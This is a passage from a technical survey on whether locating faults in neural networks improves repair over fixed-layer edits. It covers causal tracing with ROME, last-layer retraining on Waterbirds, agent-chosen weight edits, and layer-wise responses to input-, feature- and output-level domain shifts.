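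The gain also depends on how often faults occur at each depth. If only 10% of faults were in the first two blocks and 90% were at the two late sites, with each share split equally, the gain would fall from 19.3 points to 3.8. This is another reason to report the results for each depth separately.

A locator can do worse than a fixed rule even when it finds faults far more often than chance. Suppose a method picks the right part with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Wrong choices average 49.9% accuracy in this table, so the method's expected accuracy is 92.25p + 49.9(1 − p). This is higher than the accuracy from always choosing the third block only when p exceeds 0.54, so a method that is right half the time, twice the rate of random guessing, would still do worse than the fixed rule.

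Tuning the whole network is a stronger baseline. It edits every component, so it isn't a fixed rule in the sense used here, but it also needs no localisation. It averages 90.75%, only 1.5 points below the perfect locator, and most of the difference comes from noise in the first block. A locator that makes random mistakes would have to pick the right component about 96% of the time to match it. The case for editing one component therefore has to rest on using less compute, causing fewer side effects or working better when data is scarce.

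Lee and colleagues prove that when there are few tuning examples, tuning only the first layer of a two-layer linear network can remove all the error in a case where tuning both layers on the same examples never does. For a small example of how this can happen, suppose a network computes f(x₁, x₂) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so it outputs x₁. On the new data the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the only tuning example is the input (0, 1) with the output 1. Tuning the first layer raises b₂ to 1, which makes the output correct for every input. Tuning both layers by gradient descent in very small steps ends at v = 1.27 and b₂ = 0.79. This also fits the example, but the network now outputs 1.27 for the input (1, 0), where it used to output the correct value, 1.

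The added-noise table omits both the network's accuracy before the noise and its accuracy after the noise but before any tuning, so recovery can't be calculated. The 33.7% accuracy from tuning the last layer after adding noise to the first block could be a large improvement or hardly any.

### Tracing facts and editing them

Hase and colleagues measured how well an edit worked at different layers of the same model, which is necessary to test whether finding the place improves the repair, although they did not plant any faults. They edited each of 652 facts separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. They used ROME, which makes a rank-one edit to an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes the features at each position separately.

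They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new, false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 achieves 0.88 of a possible 0.98 increase, so it scores 0.88/0.98, or 0.90. The tracing effect is a similar fraction for the true answer. It measures how much of the probability lost to noise returns when the original features around one layer are restored. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 when a prompt asks for the city of the Space Needle, and 0.001 when noise obscures the name. If restoring the features brought the probability back to 0.5, the tracing effect at that layer would be 0.499/0.922, or 0.54.

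If edits worked best where tracing locates the fact, the rewrite score would rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. Across all nine layers, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in the rewrite score.

ROME edits succeeded at almost every layer, which left little variation in success for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. No method of choosing a layer could therefore have beaten always editing layer 6 by more than one percentage point. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, but this must mostly reflect how much worse edits to the last layer are. The 99% limit was partly deliberate, because the experimenters tuned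 their methods not to exceed it.

The conclusion doesn't depend on this ceiling. On paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success and left most of it unexplained, yet adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit and three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of five neighbouring layers. Their tracing had restored five layers at a time, so this fine-tuning could cover exactly the layers identified by tracing. The table shows the share of variation in the rewrite score explained by the choice of layer, alone and with the tracing effect added.

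| Aim of the edit | ROME: layer alone | ROME: with tracing | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Fine-tuning: with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Insert the answer the model gives to the noisy prompt | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
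| Produce the true answer despite the noise | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The task in the last row is the closest to a repair, because noise has made the model fail and the edit has to restore the right answer. It also shows the largest contribution from tracing in the study, 3.2 points with fine-tuning. Even for this task, Hase and colleagues conclude that ignoring tracing and always editing an early-to-middle layer is better. In the terms used here, the gain from localisation was zero or negative.

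The experimenters looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, adding the tracing effect raised the share explained only from 92.7% to 92.9%. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. The experimenters suggest that a transformer builds up a fact gradually over many layers and that a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute, but they did not test this.

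These results concern single facts. Tracing might still identify a layer that works well on average, and a high correlation across layers, like the 0.98 reported for the masked diffusion model LLaDA, is evidence that it can. But once that layer is known, a fixed rule can use it for every fact, and tracing each new fact separately adds nothing.

### When a stronger edit removes the advantage

The measured gain can also depend on the quality of the edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on a method for making the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. It edits the model by adding a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector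 points from the average output for false answers towards the average for true ones.

With this edit, the located heads scored higher than 16 random sets of 16 heads on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. The difference was far too large to be chance, and many of the random sets had hardly any effect. By the definition above, this looks like a real advantage for the located heads.

Wang and Veitch suspected that the edit favoured these heads, because the same measurements determined both where to edit and what to add. A head whose output barely separates true answers from false ones yields a poor vector. They therefore replaced the fixed vectors with ones learned by training the model to prefer true answers. Training vectors for the selected heads then worked about as well as training them for all heads. The same random sets that had failed before also did about as well in many cases.

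They also trained edits for 24 single heads chosen at random. Five worked about as well as training all the heads, and the classifiers had not ranked any of the five highly. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work about as well. Location still matters to some extent, since 19 of the 24 heads fell short, but the classifiers did not show which heads would work.

The learned edits were less local than the description suggests. In each edited layer, the change to the output is

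(a · o) × Σ W_h b_h

where the sum runs over the chosen heads, b_h is the vector added at head h, and W_h carries that head's output into the rest of the model. The strength of the edit, a · o, depends on o, the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head can therefore use information from its neighbours, possibly including heads that the classifiers had selected. Repeating the test with a constant strength would show how much this matters. The study also covers only one behaviour in one model, and 60% of a set of 817 questions went into training the edits. With only a handful of examples, the choice of head might matter more.

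A benchmark should still follow the basic procedure and give every component the best edit available, including those the locator rejected. Otherwise, the gain may measure how well the editing method suits the chosen component.

### An attributed layer against the final layer

Yang and colleagues repair image classifiers by editing the layer with the highest attribution score, and they compare this with always editing the final layer. The table gives the main results. For backdoors, the measure is the attack success rate. For misleading patterns, it is the amount by which adding the pattern raises accuracy on its class, which should be zero. For Waterbirds, it is accuracy on the worst group, so higher is better. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the attribution-based repair's improvement the final-layer repair achieved without any search.

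| Problem | Unrepaired | Final layer | Attributed layer | Final layer's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.94 | 2.57 | 1.34 | 99% |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 87.24 | 3.01 | 1.61 | 98% |
| Backdoor with another trigger, CIFAR-10 | 99.79 | 4.49 | 0.65 | 96% |
| Backdoor with another trigger, ImageNet | 78.24 | 15.24 | 6.15 | 87% |
| Misleading pattern, CIFAR-10 | 5.58 | 2.23 | 1.86 | 90% |
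| Misleading pattern, ImageNet | 10.41 | 6.25 | 4.17 | 67% |
| Coloured patches, skin photographs | 26.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 88% |
| Background, Waterbirds | 62.90 | 66.84 | 69.18 | 63% |

The edits used one cleaned image in the first six rows and ten in the last two. The attributed version did better on the targeted measure in every row, which is hard to explain by chance, even though the results have no error bars and several rows share a dataset. But always editing the final layer achieved at least 87% of that improvement in six of the eight rows and about two thirds in the other two. On the first two backdoors, editing the final layer reduced the attack success rate to about 3%, so choosing a different layer could not have helped much.

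The advantage sometimes comes with lower overall accuracy. On the first ImageNet backdoor, the attributed version lowered attack success on images with the trigger from 3.01% to 1.61%, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 66.77%, against 67.87% for the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the attributed version had both lower attack success and higher accuracy (93.65% against 92.93%). On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group rose by 2.3 points, and overall accuracy was almost the same.

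It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right layer. The attributed version repeatedly picks a layer, edits it and checks the result, until it has closed the gap between corrupted and clean images or lost as much accuracy as it is allowed to. It may therefore edit several layers, while the fixed version edits only one. Running the same procedure with randomly chosen layers would separate the benefit of locating a layer from the benefit of editing more of them.

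Always editing the final layer may also be a weak baseline. In the added-noise table, it averaged 17 points less than editing the third block. The differences reported here are therefore upper limits on the gain from localisation, and that gain could be zero. Yang and colleagues edited every layer separately in 12 networks to check their attribution score. They could use those results to narrow the estimate by finding which fixed layer does best on average and how much the attributed layer improves on it.

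### Trying every choice of layers

Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, reports a case where a successful repair led to a false claim about localisation. An earlier version of the paper claimed that gradients computed on a network's errors show which layers to retrain. The evidence came from a ResNet-18 that misclassified 452 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Pasichnyk divided the network into seven groups of layers, measured the size of each group's gradient on those 452 images, and retrained the three groups with the largest gradients. This corrected 55 errors and caused 49 new ones, a net improvement of six.

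There are only 35 ways to choose three groups out of seven, so Pasichnyk later tried them all on a similar network with 453 errors. Repairing the three located groups removed a net seven errors, which ranked 11th. The best choice removed a net 18 errors, and the worst added a net 20. A random choice would rank 11th or higher 31% of the time, and Pasichnyk withdrew the claim.

The result leaves the claim unsupported, but it is only weak evidence that the gradients are useless. With one network and 35 choices, the located groups had to rank first to pass the usual 5% threshold, because a random choice would rank second or better 5.7% of the time. A method that usually picked one of the best five choices would nearly always fail this test.

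The effects are also tiny, with less than 0.4 points of accuracy between the best and worst results. In one run, retraining the located groups corrected 62 errors and caused 55, a net gain of seven. If each of those 117 changes was equally likely to help or harm, the net result would have a standard deviation of about 11 errors, so even the best and worst of the 35 results could depend heavily on which test images were used. Repeating the run gave a net gain of eight, but it used the same images. Another choice of three groups had a net gain of 22 in an earlier experiment and nine in the full comparison.

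There may have been little to repair. The network had no planted fault and faced no domain shift, and its training loss was already about 0.002 after one round of retraining. The remaining errors may not have come from any particular part of the network. The test did give the locator one advantage, because the gradients came from the same test images used to score the repair.

Pasichnyk sees the gradient ranking as somewhat informative at its extremes. The 15 choices that included the top-ranked group removed a net 6.2 errors on average, while the other 20 added a net 1.4. Retraining the three lowest-ranked groups together gave the second-worst result, a net increase of 14 errors. Gradients might therefore help to show which layers not to retrain. This pattern emerged only after the original claim had failed, and in a single network, so it needs to be tested on others.

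Trying every choice of layers on one network cannot measure the gain from localisation, because the best fixed rule is then the best choice for that network, and no locator can beat it. It did show that ten other choices worked better than the located layers, which the original repair score had not shown.

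## Why broad pretraining can make late-layer edits look sufficient

If every network in a benchmark began with broad pretraining, a method that always edits the last layer can, without locating any faults, score about as well as one that locates them perfectly. After such pretraining, the early layers compute features, such as edges, textures and parts of objects, that suit almost any photograph, including the test images. If those features are sound, the remaining errors must arise where the network combines features into labels, and an edit to the last layer can correct them.

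This argument concerns what a benchmark can measure, and experiments support some of its steps better than others. It fails if pretraining doesn't cover the test images, or if something damages an early layer after pretraining.

### The most that a search can add

Split a network into the part that computes the features, e(x), and the last layer, which turns them into scores, We(x) + b. For faulty network i, let R(i, j) be the lowest average loss on the new data that anyone could reach by changing component j alone. For the last layer this is

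R(i, last) = min over W and b of E[ loss(W eᵢ(x) + b, y) ]

where E is the average over new images x and their true labels y. A loss is never negative, so for any components L(i) that a method picks,

averageᵢ R(i, last) − averageᵢ R(i, L(i)) ≤ averageᵢ R(i, last)

The left side is the method's lead over always editing the last layer. If the right side is close to zero, no locator can lead noticeably. Early and late faults then look the same in the results, because a late edit removes the errors in both cases. The same bound holds for accuracy. If editing the last layer brings accuracy to 97%, no locator can lead by more than three percentage points.

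The bound applies to new images. On the images used for tuning, the last layer can often reach zero loss whatever the fault. A ResNet-50, for example, passes 2,048 features to its last layer, so if 500 tuning images have linearly independent feature vectors, some choice of last-layer weights will fit any labels for them, including wrong ones. To estimate R(i, last), an experimenter has to retrain the last layer on plenty of labelled images from the new data and test it on others. Doing this before running any locator shows how much a locator could improve on always editing the last layer.

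### Sound early layers or a hidden early fault

If a model scores well after an edit to its last layer, the early layers may have been sound, or one of them may still be faulty and the edited layer may be compensating for it.

Suppose an early fault changes the features from e(x) to e′(x), and some matrix M recovers the original features, so that e(x) = Me′(x) for every image x. Replacing the last layer's weights W with WM then compensates exactly for the fault, restoring every score, because WMe′(x) = We(x). The early fault remains, however, and anything else that uses the features still receives the faulty ones.

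The tomato classifier can illustrate the difference if its first layer has both units, max(0, r − b) and max(0, b − r). Exchanging the colours swaps their outputs, and the matrix M swaps them back. Another last layer can read the same two units and flag photographs with a bluish tint, using the score max(0, b − r) − 0.2. A positive score means "ripe" from the original last layer and "bluish" from the new one.

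| Photograph (red, blue) | Task | Intact | Colours exchanged | Ripeness layer edited | First layer edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.1) | Ripe | 0.6 | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A (0.9, 0.1) | Bluish | −0.2 | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) | −0.2 |
| C (0.3, 0.6) | Ripe | −0.2 | 0.1 (wrong) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C (0.3, 0.6) | Bluish | 0.1 | −0.2 (wrong) | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.1 |

The two edits do equally well on ripeness, and only the tint scores show that the late edit left the fault in place. If the fault had been in the ripeness layer instead of the first layer, the tint scores would have been right from the start.

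An experimenter can test for an early fault by repairing one task with a late edit, then running a second task that uses the same features, without editing its last layer. If the second task also fails on the new data, an early fault is the likely cause, especially if a single early edit then repairs both tasks. In a network with one last layer, other classes can serve as the second task, because each class has its own row of weights.

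The test can mislead in either direction. The other task may depend on features the fault did not affect, or its own last layer may be wrong for an unrelated reason. Using several tasks reduces both risks. The test is supported by reasoning and not by a direct experiment, although one experiment on rewriting a classifier's rules, described below, comes close. For planted faults, the restoration tests described earlier are more direct.

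### Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds

The best evidence for the argument comes from networks that rely on a misleading background. In the Waterbirds training set, only 240 of the 4,795 photographs show a bird against the "wrong" background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether networks trained on such data still learn what the birds look like in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on versions of the dataset that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary photographs and on birds against plain grey. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group.

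| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a bird on the wrong background during training, and it fails on most such photographs. When the background is removed, it recognises birds almost as well as a network trained only on photographs without backgrounds. It therefore has the features it needs, but the background outweighs them in the final score.

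Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a photograph is roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird contributes 2 towards "waterbird" and a land background contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network misclassifies the photograph as "landbird". Halving the background's contribution raises the total to 0.5, which gives the correct classification. A last layer can make this change if the features represent the bird and background separately.

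Deep feature reweighting repairs a network by replacing its last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression. The new layer is fitted on held-out photographs with equal numbers from each group, so the background no longer predicts the bird. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied this method to a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.8% to 91.1%.

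For comparison, group DRO, which trains the whole network to lower the highest loss among the groups, reached 90.6%. Retraining its last layer as well gave 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method of this kind beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had retrained last layers.

If ordinary training had left the early layers with poor features for birds, a network with every layer trained to resist the background should have better ones, and it should score higher after its last layer is retrained. It scored no higher, so the errors on Waterbirds probably arise in the last layer.

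That makes Waterbirds a poor dataset for testing a locator. A ResNet-50 trained on balanced backgrounds reached 91.9%, less than a point above the result from retraining only the last layer. The two figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves little room for improvement from editing any other layer.

It also changes how to read Yang and colleagues' repairs on this dataset, which left worst-group accuracy below 70% whether the edit was made in the final layer or the attributed one. Retraining the last layer can achieve far higher accuracy than either repair. The networks differ and retraining uses more labelled photographs, but the final-layer repair probably scored low because of the form of the edit and the small number of examples, rather than the choice of layer.

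### How much of this comes from pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues varied the architecture and the pretraining, and measured feature quality by the accuracy of a retrained last layer. They conclude that the pretraining strategy has a very significant effect on feature quality. Strong regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training, helped little on most datasets.

Their best results came from fine-tuning a pretrained ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and then retraining its last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy reached 97%, so the same kind of repair left an error of 3%, compared with 8.9% for the ResNet-50. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and 94% of the blond people pictured are women, worst-group accuracy reached 92%. These figures show that better features raise the limit on what a late edit can achieve, but not how much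 pretraining alone contributed, because ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in more than its pretraining.

The same study found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rises linearly with accuracy on ordinary data. As a benchmark adopts more accurate networks, early-layer edits will therefore tend to add less, unless its designers also change the faults or domain shifts it tests.

In a third dataset, FMOW, the task is to classify the building or land use in satellite images into one of 62 classes. Even after retraining, the best accuracy for the worst region was 50%. Izmailov and colleagues note that these images look unlike those in ImageNet, so a network has to learn the relevant features from the task's own data. The large remaining error fits the argument that late-layer edits fall short when pretraining covers the test images poorly. But many of the classes may also be hard to tell apart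 from above, and the test images are more recent than the training images. Only repairing earlier layers on the same data could show whether the network could have learned better features.

Broad pretraining isn't always necessary for a late edit to work. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks without it on Dominoes, a set of artificial pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image below that determines the label. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier fitted to the same features still recovered the right label with high accuracy when the lower image was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in only 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new classifier did nearly as well as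 possible with all three kinds of lower image.

So a late edit can succeed if the network has already learned the features it needs, however it learned them. A few training pictures that contradict the misleading cue may be enough to teach them. The networks that failed on cars and trucks had neither such pictures nor pretraining. The Waterbirds network trained with perfectly matching backgrounds also had no contradicting pictures, but it had been pretrained on ImageNet and could still recognise the birds. This contrast fits the argument, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

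A direct test would train one architecture from random weights, from narrow pretraining and from broad pretraining, expose the networks to the same domain shift, and repair each layer separately. If the argument is right, the advantage of repairing the best layer over repairing the last one should shrink as pretraining becomes broader. Izmailov and colleagues' measure provides only the last-layer results for this comparison, because it doesn't involve edits to earlier layers.

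### Layers for rewriting a classifier's rule

Santurkar and colleagues compared rank-one edits at different layers of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. They used ten exemplars to change how the network treated concepts redrawn as snow or graffiti. The later the layer, the more errors the edit corrected, both in the exemplars' class and in other classes. Earlier layers had done worse in initial trials, so the main experiments used only four layers of the VGG networks and three of each ResNet, mostly from the later half.

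These networks had no separate pretraining, but training on ImageNet should have given them broadly useful features. The result supports editing a late layer, but not the very last one, because the comparison stops at the last convolutional layer and a standard VGG16 has three more layers after it.

The form of the edit may also favour late layers. A rank-one edit redirects a single pattern of features, so it works best where one pattern represents the whole concept. Late layers are more likely to have a pattern for "snow", whereas early layers respond to edges and colours that snow shares with many other things. The comparison therefore shows where this kind of edit works best on redrawn concepts, but it does not show where the errors arose.

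With single-layer fine-tuning, errors in the exemplars' class again fell as the layer got later, and the second-to-last layer was best overall, but this time performance on other classes with the same redrawn concept seemed to get worse. Compensation would produce this pattern. If all the snowy training images show police vans, a late layer can learn that snow means "police van", which corrects the errors for police vans and creates new ones for fire trucks.

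Something similar may have happened with the typographic attacks. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning fixed many of these errors by adjusting class biases, the constants added to each class's score. Making "iPod" less likely for every image would correct the predictions for teapots with notes on them and explain why the model did worse on real iPods.

An edit's depth alone therefore doesn't determine whether it removes a weakness or compensates for it. The rank-one edit had to give the altered concept the features of the original, while fine-tuning only had to produce the right label for a few images of one class. The two methods performed differently on other classes, as expected from the reasoning about shared features.

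### Where weight-editing agents make their changes

When Ropinski and Kranz let language models choose which weights of an image classifier to change, GPT-6 Astra changed the last layer in 291 of 292 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 296 of 308. Opus typically changed the rows of only two classes, and 2–8% of the features in those rows.

Astra edited earlier layers in four attempts and Opus in 14. All but one of these 18 attempts changed the same kind of weight, a constant in the normalisation layer just before the last ReLU of a ResNet-18. That layer is still close to the output. Twelve of Opus's 14 were on Waterbirds with that architecture. The table divides these attempts by how the classifier was trained.

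| Training of the classifier | Opus's attempts | Attempts with an edit before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 5 |
| Label smoothing | 8 | 2 |
| ENN | 16 | 4 |
| ERT | 16 | 1 |

ENN and ERT prepare the features for edits to the last layer. Opus's changes to that layer were about five times as large on the classifiers with standard training as on the prepared ones. Ropinski and Kranz conclude that a small, ordinary edit is enough after preparation, while a standard network needs a large edit or one in an earlier layer.

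This experiment is the closest the benchmark comes to testing the argument from features. The requests and the architecture stayed the same while the features changed, and the need for earlier edits fell. If the attempts were independent, a difference as large as the one between standard training and ERT would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But every network started from ImageNet weights, so the experiment varied the fine-tuning, not the pretraining.

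The choice of layer has other possible explanations. Most requests to the agent were to move a concept to another class or to stop the network from confusing two classes. Both are changes to how features map to labels, and nobody had planted a fault in an early layer.

The tools may also have encouraged late edits. One call could change up to 65,536 weights, enough to rewrite any last layer in the benchmark. The first layer of a ResNet-18 would also have fitted easily, but a convolutional layer in its final stage has about 2.4 million weights. Another tool listed how much each feature contributed to the difference between two classes' scores, which points directly to weights in the last layer. Ropinski and Kranz cite the work on last-layer retraining as a reason the last layer is a natural place for small edits. They did not run agents that had to edit elsewhere, so the counts show where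 the agents preferred to edit, not where edits would have worked best.

The model doesn't always prefer late-layer edits. The agent in Li and colleagues' study was also Claude Opus 5.5, and it repaired many networks by editing early and middle layers. Most of the faults in that study were in the body of the network or in the input images.

That study also provides some evidence that broad pretraining does not make a late edit sufficient to repair a damaged network. Its classifiers were public ImageNet models. Li and colleagues compared the agent with a set of repair scripts they wrote, one of which refits the last layer. They used labelled images to select the best script or pair of scripts for each faulty model. On five kinds of fault that the scripts were not designed for, the agent's median recovery was at least 0.3 higher than the selected scripts' for all five on the transformer and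 for four on the ResNet-50.

If refitting the last layer had been enough, this selection should have found it, but the evidence is weakened because the scripts had only 500 labelled images for 1,000 classes. With so few images, a refitted last layer may fall far short of the best that late editing could achieve. The CIFAR-10 classifier with noise in its first block is clearer evidence that refitting the last layer can be insufficient, since tuning that layer gave only 33.7% accuracy.

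### Language models in which early edits do more

Language models have some of the broadest pretraining of any networks, so if breadth alone made late edits sufficient, these models should show it clearly. At least one study found the opposite. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of language models so that they would answer truthfully even when instructed to lie.

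They gave each model pairs of prompts about the same facts, one asking for a false answer and the other for a true one. For each weight they computed

score = |weight| × (v × activity under "false" − (1 − v) × activity under "true")

where activity is the average size of the input that the weight multiplies, and v sets the balance between the two conditions. They then selected the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and shrank, deleted or reversed them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit raised the share of honest answers under instructions to deceive from 31.0% to 87.7% on one benchmark.

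One experiment tested which layers mattered by applying the same edit to only some of them. In Llama, Phi and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 28 to 32 layers, editing just the first 13 to 16 gave 95% of the improvement from editing every layer. Starting from the output end, it took the last 19 to 31 layers to get as much. The middle of the network seems to matter most, since it belongs to both groups. Editing layer 13 of Llama alone gave 46% of the full improvement. Late edits could even reduce the improvement. In Phi, editing only the first 26 layers gave 123% of the full improvement.

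The pattern was less clear in a fourth model, Falcon, where getting 95% of the improvement required either the first 14 or the last 19 of its 22 layers. The effect also didn't simply follow the number of selected weights. In Falcon and Qwen2.5-7B, these weights were spread across the layers or lay towards the end, but most of the effect still came from the first half.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute this to when the model's answer is determined. The relevant weights act while the model processes the instruction to lie. An edit before the answer is determined changes what later layers receive, whereas a later edit has to reverse that answer.

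The experiment is a limited counter-example because it never changed the output layer, which turns the final features into scores for words, so it did not test the nearest equivalent of retraining a classifier's last layer. It also switched parts of one fixed edit on and off instead of looking for the best edit at each depth. R(i, last) could therefore still be low in these models. But the results do show that late layers are not the best place for every kind of edit to a broadly pretrained model.

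Early edits don't always work better in language models either. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues cite a study of CreativityNeuro, a related method that makes a model's writing more varied and works mainly through the later layers. They attribute the difference mostly to the task, because variety depends on which of many acceptable words the model picks, and the layers nearest the output influence that choice most directly. But the two methods also select different weights. They have not yet repeated the layer test on the lying task with CreativityNeuro's selection, which would show whether the task or the selection makes the difference.

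## Choosing domain shifts that call for edits at different depths

A locator can beat the best rule that always edits the same layer only if the best layer to edit differs between test cases. Experimenters who plant faults can arrange this by planting them in different layers. Domain shifts are closer to the errors that developers face, but experimenters can't place them in a chosen layer, so they have to find the best layer for each shift by editing the layers and comparing the results.

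A shift is decisive if editing one layer beats editing any other layer by more than the scores vary between runs. Suppose each edit is repeated n times, and layers a and b have average scores m_a and m_b with standard deviations s_a and s_b. The lead m_a − m_b has a standard error of √((s_a² + s_b²)/n). With three runs, a lead of less than about three standard errors could easily be due to chance, because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation.

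### Which changes each layer can undo

Lee and colleagues use a two-layer network to explain why the type of shift should matter. The network computes f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, φ applies ReLU to each entry of Bx, and v holds the last layer's weights. They assume the network gives the correct output y for every original input x.

In an input-level shift, each input arrives as Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the correct output is still y. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ gives

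vᵀφ(BA⁻¹Ax) = vᵀφ(Bx) = y

so a change to the first layer removes the error on every input. A change to the last layer may not. Let A reverse the sign of every number, and suppose that all the entries of Bx are positive. The first layer then outputs φ(−Bx) = 0 for every input, and the network outputs 0 whatever v is. For example, if B leaves its input unchanged and v = (1, 1), the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) should give 3 and 4. They arrive as (−1, −2) and (−3, −1), and the last layer receives (0, 0) both times.

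In an output-level shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct output becomes ty for some number t. Replacing v with tv solves this exactly. Changing only the first layer may not work. For example, if t = −1 and all the entries of v are positive, the correct outputs are negative wherever y was positive. But ReLU never outputs a negative number, so vᵀφ(B′x) can't be negative for any first-layer weights B′.

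This second counterexample depends on the change of sign. If t is positive, φ(tBx) = tφ(Bx), so multiplying B by t works just as well as multiplying v by t, and the shift is not decisive. A designer who wants cases for the last layer should therefore exchange labels rather than rescale outputs by a positive factor.

The proof for input-level shifts also assumes that the first layer can take any weights, but a convolutional layer has to apply the same small filters across the whole image. If every photograph is rotated by 90°, rotating the first layer's filters produces the right features, but they are still arranged sideways when they reach the next convolutional layer. The first layer therefore can't undo the rotation alone, even though rotation is linear and invertible. Random noise can't be represented by a fixed matrix A, and no layer can remove it completely. The proofs can therefore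 help narrow the search for suitable shifts, but experiments are needed to establish which ones are decisive.

### Seven constructed shifts

Lee and colleagues tested seven shifts across the three types. The input-level shifts, CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C, corrupt ordinary photographs with noise, blur, snow and similar effects at the highest severity. The feature-level shifts, Living-17 and Entity-30, keep the classes but change the kinds of animal or object within them.

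The three output-level shifts are CIFAR-Flip, Waterbirds and CelebA. CIFAR-Flip keeps the CIFAR-10 photographs but changes each label y, numbered 0 to 9, to 9 − y. The target photographs in Waterbirds contain every combination of label and background equally often, and those in CelebA contain every combination of label and gender equally often.

The CIFAR networks were ResNet-26s trained from random weights, and the others were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Tuning used from 400 labelled target images for Waterbirds and CelebA to 5,000 for ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last column shows results for a method, explained below, that sets each layer's learning rate from its gradients.

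| Dataset | Type of shift | Not tuned | Whole network | Best-layer search | Relative gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Input | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 | Feature | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds | Output | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
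| CelebA | Output | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

The paper describes all of these as average accuracies, but the Waterbirds and CelebA figures are presumably worst-group accuracies, since 31.7% is below chance on a balanced two-class task.

Tuning the first block worked best for input-level shifts, a middle block for feature-level shifts, and the last layer for output-level shifts. Best-layer search beat tuning the whole network on all seven datasets, but some of the leads were small. The lead was 0.4 points on Living-17, where the two methods had standard errors of 0.3 and 0.7, and 1.9 points on Waterbirds, where both had standard errors of 1.2.

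Tuning a single layer can beat tuning the whole network by a large margin even when it doesn't matter which layer is tuned. Tuning every weight on a few hundred images can overfit, so two different layers could both beat it by the same amount. If tuning the first block and tuning the last layer each scored 90% and tuning everything scored 85%, best-layer search would lead by five points although the choice of layer made no difference. A tester therefore needs the score for each block to see whether a shift favors edits at a particular depth.

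Lee and colleagues give those scores as numbers for Living-17, in a further experiment with a CLIP model based on the ViT-B/16 transformer.

| Part tuned | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| First layers | 74.6 |
| Block 1 | 75.3 |
| Block 2 | 81.6 |
| Block 3 | 86.1 |
| Block 4 | 82.9 |
| Last layer | 72.6 |
| Whole network | 77.3 |

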